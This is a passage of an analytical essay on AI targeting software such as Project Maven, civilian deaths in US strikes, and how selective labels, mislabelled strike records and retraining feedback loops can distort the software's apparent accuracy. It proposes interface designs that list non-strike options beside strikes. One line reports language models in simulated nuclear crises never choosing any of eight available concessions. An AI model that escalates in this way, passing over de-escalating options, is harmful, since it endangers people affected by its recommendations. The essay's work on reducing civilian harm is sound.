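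But other things changed besides Maven. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Donald Bolduc, the general who then headed US special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for who could be a target "changed dramatically". Officers lower in the chain of command also gained the power to approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

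The looser rules came nine months before the software, so the "before" period mixes two sets of rules. Comparing those nine months with the months just after Maven arrived would be fairer, but it would cover few strikes, and other changes could still distort it. The looser rules alone might explain the whole rise, or Maven might explain a good deal of it. Shabibi (2026) acknowledges that the Pentagon's secrecy about which strikes used AI makes firm conclusions close to impossible. The article's headline is *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, but its subtitle is more careful, stating only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. That seems right, and it counts against promises that Maven will reduce harm.

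The death counts are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths across its whole record of US actions there, while US forces have confirmed five. Early Maven also mainly detected objects in video and did not present a ranked list of strikes, so even a clean result would be evidence about the effect of faster detection, not of leaving out options other than strikes.

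During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two people. A survivor, who lost an arm, told NPR that he and the two who died were friends on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. Without the software, perhaps nobody would have had to decide about that vehicle. The raid was 300 metres away, so the commander had reason to worry about the vehicle and probably had very little time.

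### The waits that nobody investigates

All of these cases became public because something went badly wrong. The Kabul strike got unusual scrutiny because journalists could visit the house and trace Ahmadi's day from security camera footage. Zenko estimates that there were 350 to 400 comparable strikes in Pakistan with no such record. Even for Kabul, the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022) is classified. An earlier Inspector General audit (2021) found that Central Command's units had followed its requirements on civilian casualties inconsistently, so some failures may have left few records.

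Hindsight makes waiting look better than it did at the time. Now that we know the jugs held water, the strike cell's reading seems absurd. Said cautions in his summary that what is clear now was less clear then. This is fair, but it applies less to the children, who were visible on the screen at the time.

The larger gap in the evidence is that nobody has published a comparable set of cases in which officers held fire and people died as a result. The nearest candidate comes from the airport bombing. A Marine sniper told Congress in 2023 that his team had spotted a man who matched the bomber's description, had asked for permission to shoot him, and hadn't received it. CENTCOM later interviewed more than 50 additional service members, partly to find out whether anyone had identified the bomber beforehand, and concluded that the man was somebody else. If so, holding fire spared a person who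 wasn't the bomber, and nobody would have investigated the decision if the attack hadn't followed.

Waiting surely went badly in other cases. An officer who lets a van go will rarely learn whether its cargo killed anyone, and when an officer rightly holds fire, there is no strike to investigate. McKenzie made a similar point about attacks his forces had prevented, saying it is "very difficult to prove the negative". Cases like Kabul can therefore show that waiting would sometimes have saved lives, but not how often it would have led to deaths. Estimating that would require records of the targets officers did not strike.

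## What records of past strikes cannot teach a system

Militaries usually know much more about the targets they struck than about the ones they left alone. Developers who train or test targeting software on strike records therefore face the problem of selective labels, where data include outcomes only for cases in which somebody made a particular decision. This can make the software look more accurate than it is, and it leaves the software without data on the results of waiting or capture.

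### Bail and small loans

Bail decisions are the standard example. As *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) explains, a court learns whether a defendant would skip a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. This limits how well a developer can test whether software would choose better than the judges did. The developer can look up what happened after a judge released someone the software would have jailed, but has no record of what a defendant would have done when the judge chose jail and the software would have chosen release.

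D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same one-sided gap at a company that made very small loans. The company could use its data to test the software where it was stricter than the loan officers. But when the software favoured an applicant the officers had turned down, there was no loan, so nobody knew whether the applicant would have repaid one.

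Hidden information makes this worse. A judge may jail someone for a reason that isn't in the file, such as a threat in the courtroom. The defendants who go free are then safer than their files suggest, and software that learns from them will underestimate the danger from the people in jail. In a 2018 study of New York City, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones who handled similar cases. They estimated that if an algorithm chose whom to release, released defendants could commit up to about 25% less crime without more people being jailed. So researchers can learn a good deal from selective labels when judges differ enough and the courts record results reliably.

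### 90% or 70%

Suppose targeting software nominates 1,000 vehicles. Officers strike 600 and pass over 400. Reports written after the strikes list 540 of the 600 as valid targets, meaning vehicles the software had classified correctly. Someone who divides 540 by 600 could conclude that the software is 90% accurate.

Suppose that only 160 of the 400 other vehicles were valid targets. The software was then right about 540 + 160 = 700 of the 1,000 vehicles, or 70%. Officers rejected 240 of the 300 vehicles it nominated wrongly, so the 90% reflects both the software's nominations and the officers' checks. A commander who credits it all to the software may decide that officers can spend less time checking, and the share of valid strikes would then fall towards 70%.

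Nobody could calculate the 70% from the strike record, because the record leaves out the 160 valid targets among the 400 vehicles that officers passed over. From the record alone, the overall share could be anywhere from 54%, if none of the 400 was valid, to 94%, if all of them were. The 90% rate among the 600 struck vehicles could even be lower than the overall share. If officers passed over vehicles mainly because they had run out of aircraft, the 400 might have been valid as often as the 600, or more often.

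If designers calibrate a prediction set on vehicles that officers struck, its coverage guarantee applies to vehicles that officers would strike, not to everything the software nominates.

### What the other choices would have led to

Following up all 400 vehicles would correct the accuracy figure, but it wouldn't show how many of the 540 valid targets soldiers could have stopped at a checkpoint. A van full of weapons counts as a valid target even if a missile isn't the best response to it.

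Statisticians would say each van has a potential outcome for every action the officer could take, written Y(strike), Y(wait), Y(capture) and so on. The officer learns only the outcome of the action taken. Bail and lending are simpler because researchers know one of the outcomes in advance. A jailed defendant can't skip a hearing, and an applicant without a loan can't default on it. For the van, the outcomes of waiting, jamming and capture are uncertain. After 600 strikes, the record contains 600 outcomes for Y(strike) and none for any other action.

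Software could learn from those 600 results which weapons tend to destroy a lorry and which tend to hurt bystanders. It would have no basis for rating the checkpoint, just as a doctor who had seen only men who had surgery would have no basis for rating active surveillance. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes an approach that scores decisions by the harm that follows, including the harm of detention itself. That approach would suit the van better than counting valid targets, but it needs results from options other than strikes, which the records lack.

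### The overlap condition

To compare actions using past records, researchers need overlap, which means that people sometimes took each action in each type of case:

P(action | type of case) > 0, for every action and every type of case

In this invented example, officers did sometimes wait. A wait "ended well" if no innocent person died and the weapons didn't get through.

| | Vans | Officers waited | Waits that ended well |
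|---|---|---|---|
| Near villages | 100 | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| On open roads | 100 | 20 | 10 (50%) |

Of the 100 waits, 82 ended well. But officers mostly waited near villages, where waiting works better, so 82% is too high for vans in general. The usual correction gives more weight to waits in places where officers waited less often. Each wait on an open road counts five times, because officers waited for one van in five there, and each wait near a village counts 1.25 times. The corrected rate is (5 × 10 + 1.25 × 72) / 200 = 70%.

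If officers had never waited on open roads, the correction would require dividing by zero. The record could then establish only that waiting would have worked for between 45% and 95% of the 200 vans.

An analyst can narrow that range only by making an assumption. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, assume that similar cases have similar results, and calculate the best and worst averages consistent with that assumption. If an analyst assumes that the success rate of waiting differs by at most 30 percentage points between the two places, then waiting would work at least 60% of the time on open roads, and the overall range would shrink to between 75% and 95%. This narrower range excludes the right answer, 70%, and the analyst could not detect the mistake from the record.

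*DOLCE* (2025) discusses methods that answer an easier question by estimating the effect of a modest change to what people already do. For example, an analyst could ask what would happen if officers doubled their odds of waiting, rather than if they always waited. This works without overlap because odds of zero stay zero when doubled, but it therefore doesn't evaluate waiting where nobody has waited.

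The weighting also assumes that the record includes everything that affected both the decision and the result. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), on predicting heart attacks from electrical traces of the heart, describes a case where this fails because doctors decide whom to test partly on information that the trace doesn't contain. Similarly, an officer might wait because someone at the checkpoint has just radioed that six soldiers are ready. If the record omits the call, waiting will look safer than it is for vans with no soldiers ahead of them.

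Newer methods make better use of the data but still need these conditions. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines weighting with a model that predicts the missing results, and assumes that recorded information explains which results are missing. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) allows for a judge who knows things that aren't in the file, but then it can generally give only a range. It gives a single estimate if hidden information plays no part and there is strict overlap.

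De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections for selective labels often fail even when the data include everything the experts considered. One reason is that when experts agree, there may be no overlap between the kinds of cases they act on and the kinds they don't. They suggest using that agreement as evidence of the correct decision. If every officer declines to strike vehicles with a certain marking, software could treat those vehicles as invalid targets. This seems reasonable there, but the same reasoning would lead the software to treat striking as correct wherever all officers strike, and they may all strike because they all used the same strike-only list.

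### When the attacker writes the record

An army has one advantage over a court, because a drone can follow a van that officers leave alone, while a court can never learn whether a jailed defendant would have come back. But the army's existing labels are less reliable than records of whether someone turned up in court, which are much easier to check. A missile may burn the cargo and the driver's papers, and the people who report what was in the van often belong to the force that hit it.

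The main source of labels would probably be battle damage assessment, the official estimate of what an attack achieved. Under American doctrine, assessors first estimate the physical damage, then whether the target can still function, and finally the effect on the wider enemy system. All three estimates can be accurate even if the target should never have been chosen. A report on the school in Minab could accurately have listed the building as destroyed, and a developer who used "destroyed" as the label for a good nomination would then be training software to nominate schools.

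The first account of a strike can also be wrong about who was there. On the day of the Kabul strike, Central Command announced that large secondary explosions indicated a substantial amount of explosives in the car. The military later thought a propane tank was a more likely cause. The military took 19 days to admit the mistake, and until then a dataset built from official statements would have listed Zemari Ahmadi's Corolla as a car bomb. In September 2016, a strike in Somalia killed up to 22 members of friendly forces, according to a caption in Shabibi's article. The Pentagon first described the dead as al-Shabaab fighters, but a later review concluded that they belonged to a local militia.

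The rule for counting the dead sometimes determines whether a person is labelled a combatant. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration in effect counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence cleared them after their deaths. The government denied in 2016 that it automatically did so. In 2015 The Intercept published leaked documents about an American campaign in Afghanistan, and a source alleged that the military labelled unintended victims "enemy killed in action" unless evidence emerged that they weren't. Under such a rule, a lack of information about a dead person is recorded as evidence in favour of the strike.

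Visits to strike sites can reveal far more civilian deaths than official records show. In 2017 the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal reported what they found at the sites of 103 air strikes in northern Iraq. One in five strikes had killed civilians, a rate 31 times higher than the coalition had acknowledged. Their sample covered only a few areas, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere, but even an error a tenth as large would badly distort any software trained on the official figures.

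In the example with 1,000 nominations, suppose one in ten of the 540 strikes listed as valid was a mistake. The share of valid strikes falls from 90% to 81%, and accuracy across all nominations falls from 70% to about 65%. Collecting more reports of the same kind wouldn't correct either figure.

### Ten per cent and eleven per cent

Errors can build up if developers retrain software on the results of its own nominations. Researchers have studied this most closely in predictive policing, where software forecasts crime to guide police patrols.

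Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied the published algorithm of one such product, PredPol, to drug crimes that police in Oakland, California, had recorded. In HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Lum reports that the algorithm would have sent officers almost exclusively to poorer, minority neighbourhoods, although health surveys suggested that drug use was spread across much of the city. The two researchers explain in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that even representative records become unrepresentative once police follow the algorithm, because officers find more crime in the places they visit.

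Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved how extreme the result can be in a simple model:

1. An urn contains red and black balls, which represent the recorded crimes in two neighbourhoods.
2. Each day, someone draws a ball and puts it back. Its colour determines which neighbourhood the only police officer visits.
3. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

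Suppose a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in the red neighbourhood and 11% of the time in the black one. A fair split would send about 52% of visits to the black neighbourhood, but in the long run the model sends all of them there. If the two rates are equal, the split settles more or less arbitrarily, depending on the starting records and early luck. In a simulation with Oakland data, one area should have received 56.7% of the police and ended up with 100%. Including crimes that residents reported themselves reduced the error but didn't eliminate it.

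In targeting, the colours of the balls in the urn could stand for pickup trucks and vans. If strikes on pickups produce slightly more "valid" reports, retrained software will nominate more pickups, and officers will strike more of them. Bad labels would speed this up, because a rule that counts unidentified dead people as enemies would add a ball after almost every strike, while the original urn gains one only when a police officer finds a crime.

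A similar loop could keep a list strike-only. If officers see only strikes, the record fills up with results of strikes. Designers would want a success rate for the checkpoint before listing it beside the missile, but they never get one, so they leave it out of the next version too. This is an inference from how selective labels work, and nobody has demonstrated it in a real targeting system.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining only on accepted cases can lead as far from the right model as the model's settings allow, even if the population never changes. In the paper's example, every case is positive, but the model is trained only on labels for the 10% that it accepts. It learns to give those cases the highest probability of being positive that it can, and because of its simple form, it then gives the unseen 90% an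 equally high probability of being negative. The proposed remedy is to assume the worst about unseen cases within a plausible range, which performed nearly as well in a simulated lending market as having all the labels. The method helps most when that range is narrow, but for an action that officers have never tried, the record may support no range narrower than 0% to 100%.

Some of the evidence from policing is less alarming. The Markup (2021) reports that PredPol's founders studied Los Angeles and found roughly the same arrest rates for people of colour whether software or human analysts had picked the locations. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, object that the founders' trial didn't examine the effects of long use. But their own 300-day simulation of Baltimore found feedback loops both in predictive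 policing and in ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers wherever past crime was high. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than hot-spot policing at first, though its bias grew faster, and in some runs the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods. A headquarters that picks targets from old strike reports could likewise have a feedback loop without any AI.

### What is public about retraining

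Very little is public about whether militaries retrain targeting software on the results of strikes. The clearest statement about Maven is in *Geospatial intelligence agency making strides on Project Maven AI* (Albon, 2023), published after the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had taken over much of the programme. It reports that the agency was using scenarios from the war in Ukraine to improve its algorithms and had begun training models to recognise destroyed equipment. Such models could stop the software from nominating a tank that is already a wreck, but training them doesn't require anyone to judge whether destroying the tank was wise.

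Reuters reported in December 2024 that a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected two million hours of drone video. Its founder said the footage could train AI to spot targets and judge how well weapons work. The footage would include the results of many strikes, but Reuters did not describe how any particular targeting system uses it.

Maven's workflow ends with a damage assessment, which produces data that developers could use for retraining. It is unknown whether they feed it back into the ranking of targets or weapons. If they do, retraining automatically would be risky. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh point out that refitting a model to new data uses no information about why the old one performed poorly, so it can't guarantee an improvement.

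### Collecting the missing results

The remedy that takes the fewest resources is to follow up some of the nominations that officers pass over. In the earlier example, an army could track a random 100 of the 400 vehicles passed over. If 40 turned out to be valid targets, it would estimate overall accuracy at 70%, give or take about four percentage points. Tracking would take drone time, but it would also show what happened to vehicles that nobody struck. However, officers probably passed over the less threatening vehicles, so a good result for those wouldn't prove that waiting is safe for the others.

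Comparing strict and lenient commanders would need no extra drones. Lakkaraju and colleagues call their version of this comparison "contraction". Suppose a lenient commander approves strikes on 80 of 100 nominations and a strict one approves 60. All 80 of the lenient commander's strikes have recorded results, and the software picks the 60 it ranks highest from among them. If more of those 60 were valid than of the strict commander's 60, the software has chosen better at the same strike rate.

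This method requires the two commanders to receive similar nominations. Courts often assign judges by rota, but commanders may be responsible for quite different districts. The method also gets its data from the lenient commander's additional strikes, so an army should use differences in leniency only where they already exist. Because the method compares strikes with other strikes, analysts who want to learn about waiting would have to compare what happened to similar vans that one commander struck and another followed. They would still learn nothing about vans that every commander strikes.

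A randomised trial can avoid some of these problems if it randomises which officers get the software, rather than which vans they hit. D'Amour explains a result by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues that lets such a trial compare the two groups without knowing how many valid targets either group missed in total. Suppose each group reviews 1,000 similar nominations, and only one sees the software's recommendations. That group strikes 540 valid targets and 60 invalid ones, while the other strikes 500 and 20. Both batches contain about the same number of valid targets, so the officers without recommendations must have missed about 40 more. The recommendations therefore led to 40 more correct strikes and 40 more mistaken ones, which is a worse result overall if a mistaken strike is worse than a missed target. But the calculation depends on accurate labels for the strikes, and it assumes that officers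 should have struck every valid target.

When an action has destroyed the evidence, experts can still estimate what would have happened otherwise. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, the patient dies, and the record appears to confirm the prediction. A military panel could similarly judge which drivers soldiers might have captured instead. Its answers would be opinions, not observed outcomes. Officers from the same force might also miss the same things, so the panel should probably include people who have run checkpoints.

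An army gets direct evidence about waits and captures only if it records them. Ukraine gives drone units points for hits confirmed on video, and reportedly gives about ten times as many for helping to capture a soldier as for killing one, so an army can log captures alongside kills when it wants prisoners. A useful entry for a wait would include what the officer hoped to learn, how long the drone stayed, what the van did afterwards, and whether soldiers were waiting down the road. Without that last detail, software trained on successful waits could recommend waiting on roads where nobody is there to stop the van.

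## Ways to put non-strike alternatives in front of the decision-maker

An army that wants its officers to consider more than strikes could change the options listed on screen, the order of the questions, or who else takes part in the decision. The evidence for such changes comes mostly from studies of shoppers, patients and students, so any prediction about officers is an educated guess.

### List the alternatives beside the strikes

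When the officer selected the van, the screen would show the missile, the shells and the bomb, followed by "keep the drone on it", "stop it at the checkpoint", "jam the driver's radio" and "let it go". All seven rows would have the same columns. The checkpoint row might list the option as ready in four minutes, 75% likely to stop the weapons, 1% likely to kill a bystander and 3% likely to kill a soldier (these numbers are invented).

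Each row should also take the same effort to choose. Talbert warns that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, approval becomes the default. Maven can send an approved strike straight to an artillery unit, so choosing the checkpoint should likewise send an order to the soldiers there, rather than leaving the officer to make phone calls.

Describing the non-strike alternatives alongside the strike options is probably the proposal with the most support, though the evidence comes from other kinds of decisions. Describing the alternative to buying a DVD cut the share of people who chose to buy it by 20 percentage points, although later studies suggest that a drop of six to eight points is more typical. An Australian decision aid that included active surveillance, which means monitoring the cancer instead of treating it immediately, led more men with low-risk prostate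 cancer to choose that option.

Estimates for non-strike options are less reliable than those for strikes, because planners can model munitions far better than checkpoints. Leaving the checkpoint's estimate blank would make the missile look like the safer choice, but a precise figure would hide the uncertainty. A range, such as 50% to 90%, may be the best compromise.

### Ask whether to act before showing which targets

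Before ranking the three vehicles, the software could prompt the officer to say whether anyone needs to act against them now, and why. Without that prompt, an officer who starts from a list of nine ways to destroy a vehicle may never state a purpose. If the officer answers "to keep the weapons out of the next town," the checkpoint could serve that purpose as well as a missile.

This order of questions has less support. Consumer researchers have argued that being able to choose nothing makes people ask whether any option is good enough, instead of only which is best. But an officer can't settle that question before seeing the strike options, because the answer may depend on whether the safest one has a 1% or a 12% chance of killing a bystander. The software would therefore have to ask again at the end, and people who see the same question twice for every vehicle could soon start clicking through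 it without reading.

Talbert proposes a related step, in which the decision-maker gives a one-sentence reason why the target meets the criteria now. This could expose a badly identified van, but it would not prompt the decision-maker to consider stopping the van at a checkpoint unless the sentence also had to explain why a strike is better.

For a planned strike, someone decided days earlier whether to strike. The screen could show who that was, what alternatives they compared, and how old the target record is. If an outdated record did cause the strike on the school in Minab, seeing its age might have led someone to check a recent photograph.

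### Name innocent explanations one by one

Next to "carrying weapons", the screen could list "farmer taking goods to market", "aid worker" and "family moving house". Doctors who saw a longer list of diagnoses gave more weight to the possibilities missing from the shorter list, and officers who saw these innocent explanations might give more weight to the possibility that a driver is innocent.

Each explanation should come with something the drone could observe that would be less likely if the driver were hostile. For the van, that might be the driver stopping at a market or children getting out.

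People who know the district should write the examples, because far-fetched ones, such as a film crew, can backfire. This list also gives the officer no reason to think of the checkpoint when the van really is carrying weapons.

Targeting software can already make a check compulsory. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that requires operators to search for schools, hospitals and homes within a set distance of a target. The search always includes the military's global list of protected sites, which can be out of date. Users choose the search distance and any additional data, so a hurried headquarters could make the check minimal.

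### Show what waiting costs

Next to "keep the drone on it", the software could show how long the van will take to reach the town, how much fuel the drone has, which other units want the drone, and how likely the van is to escape. It should also show what the decision-maker might learn by waiting and when, such as at a fuel stop in six minutes, because showing only the drawbacks would discourage waiting.

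Houston Cantwell, a retired US brigadier general, described such a decision to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In 2010 he was flying an F-16 over an American convoy in Afghanistan when the convoy came under fire from four directions in a town. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings, but he held off because he could see that the fire was doing little damage and he worried about the people living there. A gunship destroyed the firing positions 15 minutes later. Cantwell had not ruled out a strike, but he chose to wait for a safer one without needing a prompt. A less experienced pilot might have needed to see the gunship's arrival time listed next to the option to bomb.

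The chance of escape is the hardest figure to supply, because armies seldom record what happened after a wait. The software could show a threshold instead. In the earlier example, where destroying a valid target gains 10 points and the officer is 80% sure about the van, striking now is worth 2 points. If more watching would show what the van is, waiting is worth 8 × (1 − e) points, where e is the chance that a valid target escapes. Waiting is better as long as e is below 75%, so the officer only has to judge whether escape is more likely than that.

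The threshold is sensitive to how bad an escape would be. If each escape counts as a loss of 15 points instead of zero, the threshold falls from 75% to 30%. The commander has to set that value, because drone video can't show how bad an escape would be.

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns about anchoring, in which people's later judgements stay too close to an initial figure even when new information suggests something else. Dorsey's example is a machine's estimate of civilian casualties, but displaying "chance of escape: 30%" could have the same effect. Showing a wrong estimate could be worse than showing none.

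### Have officers write options before seeing the machine's

The software would show the van, the road and the friendly units nearby, but hold back the nine strike options until the officer had typed or dictated a few possible responses. Then it would show its list alongside the officer's. An officer who had already written "checkpoint" would notice that the software's list didn't include one.

Talbert recommends something similar for confidence scores, which the software would reveal only after the analyst had recorded a first judgement. Withholding the options themselves in the same way could reduce anchoring. It could also give commanders practice in making these judgements without help, an ability Dorsey worries they will lose if they keep following recommendations.

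But people's own lists have gaps too. Two of 12 graduate students who spent over an hour on their own department's recruitment problem missed the action that raters later ranked first. An officer with 72 seconds might write only "strike". So this proposal works best with a full menu, which can show options the officer forgot.

A headquarters could also have officers start each shift by writing down responses to typical cases, such as a suspicious van approaching a friendly checkpoint. The software would display these responses when such a case came up. Writing them in advance takes no time from the decision, but the officers might face a case they had not imagined.

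### Give a separate team the job

Someone who isn't running the strike could be assigned to propose alternatives to it. While the officer compared weapons, a colleague on the same shift would look for soldiers on the van's route and tell the officer about any. The experiments on generating options support this idea, since each graduate student thought of only about 14% of the actions the group produced. Those students worked separately, so the colleague should probably start without seeing the nine strikes.

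The US Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) created teams to advise commanders on the civilian population around a target, and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for training and research. It also called for red teams. ProPublica reports that the idea was to embed prevention specialists within targeting teams.

American intelligence doctrine, quoted by the DoD Inspector General (2026), gives red teams the job of fully exploring "alternatives in plans and operations", which would include the checkpoint. The action plan gave red teams the narrower purpose of avoiding mistaken identifications. A team with that purpose would ask whether the van was really carrying weapons, but might not consider alternatives to striking it.

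The programme made progress before it stalled. The Army restarted a red-teaming school in 2023, and the DoD Inspector General found that the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives by February 2025. That same month, officials proposed eliminating or shrinking the centre. By the end of the 2025 fiscal year, the department had not fully completed any of the objectives. As of April 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced no decision on the proposal, but the Army had already stopped funding the red-team instructors.

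The civilian-protection staff had shrunk from just under 200 people to about two dozen by the time the war with Iran began, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Central Command had one of its 16 staff left. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the centre went from 40 people to nine while developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. It is unknown whether a full staff would have caught the error in Minab.

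Hegseth had polled senior commanders about the programme in early 2025, giving them a restricted list of three options: cut 65% of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or close the programme. Nine commanders chose the 65% cut. The leaders of two commands rejected all three options and asked to keep the whole programme. So some senior officers do add an option they weren't offered, at least when they have time to write a memo.

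The Pentagon may partly restore its civilian protection program. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed restoring 70 full-time posts, which would let regional commands rebuild their staffs. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026) described the idea as still under consideration at the end of August. But according to Defense One, the tasks listed in Colby's memo are investigating harm, reporting to Congress and paying victims. These all come after a strike, so the posts could return without anyone regaining the job of proposing alternatives beforehand.

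Other signs are mixed at best. The Pentagon told the inspector general that it expected to finish reviewing its civilian-harm policy by the end of 2026. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that the United States sent no delegation to a September 2026 multinational meeting on protecting civilians, part of an effort it had co-founded. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) finds that the military has not accounted for dozens of people harmed in 2025.

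Little public evidence shows how well the teams worked. Defense One reports that staff sometimes acted as a red team and pushed back on strikes, and that Central Command told Hegseth's top staff the programme had made its forces more precise and more lethal. Congress's auditors recommended in 2024 that the department set measures for the plan's effects, but the department disagreed. A team like this could easily fail without anyone noticing, for instance if colleagues came to expect its objections and stopped listening.

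### Make the alternatives a requirement

Any of these designs could disappear in the next software update unless a rule protects it. Talbert wants doctrine to require targeting systems to present competing hypotheses, alternative targets and explicit uncertainty. But a system could meet that requirement in full and still list only strikes, by naming innocent explanations, adding a fourth vehicle as a possible target, and noting that the software is 80% sure about the van.

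A rule for targeting software would have to refer explicitly to non-strike alternatives. It could require the system to show at least one such alternative that the unit can carry out, or the reason there is none, before anyone approves a strike on an unplanned target. Procurement officials could test a product against that wording.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, approach the same problem from the debate on autonomous weapons. Many people in that debate demand "meaningful human control", which means that a person must be able to judge and stop an attack, not merely press a button. Amoroso and colleagues extend the demand to decision support systems. In their account, people must be in a position to:

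- check whether what the software perceives is true;
- form a considered judgement of its recommendations;
- work out the likely effects of acting on them;
- filter its information and advice.

They recommend software that slows people down at high-stakes points, a clear division of responsibility along the chain of command, and training people to be sceptical of the machine. They would prefer a treaty but would accept national doctrine and military manuals.

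A reviewer with 20 seconds per name would meet none of these conditions. But an officer with nine accurate strikes and plenty of time could meet all four without thinking of the checkpoint, because the conditions concern only what the software produced. Amoroso and colleagues nearly identify this gap when they discuss Daniel Kahneman's observation that people treat information they can't see as if it didn't exist. They note that a machine's targets are in plain view, while proposing a different course of action takes effort. A fifth condition could require that people be able to see, or quickly obtain, responses that the software did not recommend.

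### Objections to a longer list

Officers may never choose the added options. Language models in simulated nuclear crises had eight concessions available and used none. Rare use doesn't prove that the options are useless, since an officer may compare a missile strike with a checkpoint stop and rightly choose the strike. But some options would be tokens, and the way to tell is to see what happens when somebody selects one. "Stop it at the checkpoint" is a real option if selecting it sends an order to particular soldiers, but it works the same as a reject button if it only closes the window.

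Adding four non-strike alternatives for each of the three vehicles would clutter the list, increasing it from nine options to 21. The software could show only the best strike on the selected vehicle and collapse the other two, which would leave five rows, one for that strike and four for the alternatives. Experiments in which shorter lists made people more accurate support shortening the list this way, because the software would have compared the strikes before hiding any.

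Delay can kill people. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that strict rules once made the United States pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. He asked how many people died as a result, which is a reasonable question, though nobody can answer it. But the delay in those years came from requiring a four-star general to approve every bomb, while an extra row on a screen might take seconds to read. When troops are under fire, a headquarters could sensibly drop the compulsory questions and keep the extra rows.

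Sometimes the unit can't carry out a non-strike alternative, because there is no checkpoint or the soldiers have no way to stop a van. If the software hid that row, the officer couldn't tell whether anyone had considered the option. Greying it out and giving the reason, such as "no soldiers within 20 minutes", would be better. A commander who saw that message 300 times in a month might decide to station soldiers closer.

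The software might also rank waiting last every time. If it did so after comparing likely results, the officer should take that seriously. But if it used criteria like those in Maven's demonstration, such as distance and munitions, a low rank would only mean that the criteria don't suit waiting. Designers could rank strikes only against each other and show the non-strike alternatives unranked, in a fixed place on the screen, until someone has data good enough to compare the two groups.

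### When there are only seconds

Crews facing an incoming missile can't capture a driver instead of firing, and if they wait to learn more, the missile will land. Talbert accepts that some guardrails must relax in missile defence but would keep them for deliberate strikes. Holding fire can still be right, as it would have been when Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Because crews can't read through a list of options in a few seconds, the army has to compare the options beforehand and give crews a rule for what to do when the software and other evidence disagree.

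Amoroso and colleagues distinguish inherent from induced time scarcity, which helps in deciding which cases deserve this exemption. Time is inherently scarce when the missile's flight sets the deadline, while scarcity is induced when commanders press people to keep up with the machine, as Israeli sources alleged happened in Gaza. A quota of decisions per hour also induces scarcity.

Even when time is inherently scarce, a faster decision isn't always better. A nuclear missile typically lands within 30 minutes of launch. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that faster detection by AI would give leaders more time to think, as some people hope, because leaders would have to spend the extra minutes checking that the alarm was real. Decisions to intercept and to retaliate need different screens, because acting on a false alarm wastes an interceptor in the first case but could start a nuclear war in the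 second.

When a strike is planned in advance, there is time to prepare a full list of options, state the purpose, use a red team and review old records again. In the van case, the officer has only a minute or two, which is enough to check an answer the staff prepared earlier but not to work one out.

Deptula argues that tools for reducing civilian harm would not apply in a war with China, where forces might face tens of thousands of targets a day. That seems right for an invasion fleet at sea, where there are few bystanders and no one could be captured at a checkpoint. His argument is less convincing for a vehicle in a town, however large the war. A headquarters could show the full list of options, including alternatives to a strike, only for unplanned targets near civilians or friendly troops.

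### An experiment with three menus

Researchers have not yet described a simulated strike decision that compared a strike-only list with a fuller one. An experiment could make this comparison by randomly assigning officers to three groups. The first would see the nine strikes. The second would see the same strikes along with non-strike alternatives in equal detail. The third would see no list and write their own options.

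Everyone should give their decision in words, to someone playing a staff member. Officers with the strike-only list could then still order the drone to keep watching, and the researchers would learn how often they thought of it. If the officers with no list chose the checkpoint far more often than those who saw nine strikes, the list would probably be keeping officers from thinking of it.

Waiting must be right in some scenarios and wrong in others, and the officers must be able to tell which from the details. In one version, the van is 40 minutes from the town and about to stop for fuel. In another, reliable intelligence confirms an imminent attack, the van is two minutes from a crowded market, and no soldiers are near. Otherwise the researchers couldn't distinguish better judgement from general hesitation, as these invented results show:

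| | Officers who wait when waiting is right | Officers who wait when striking is right |
|---|---|---|
| Strike-only list | 10% | 10% |
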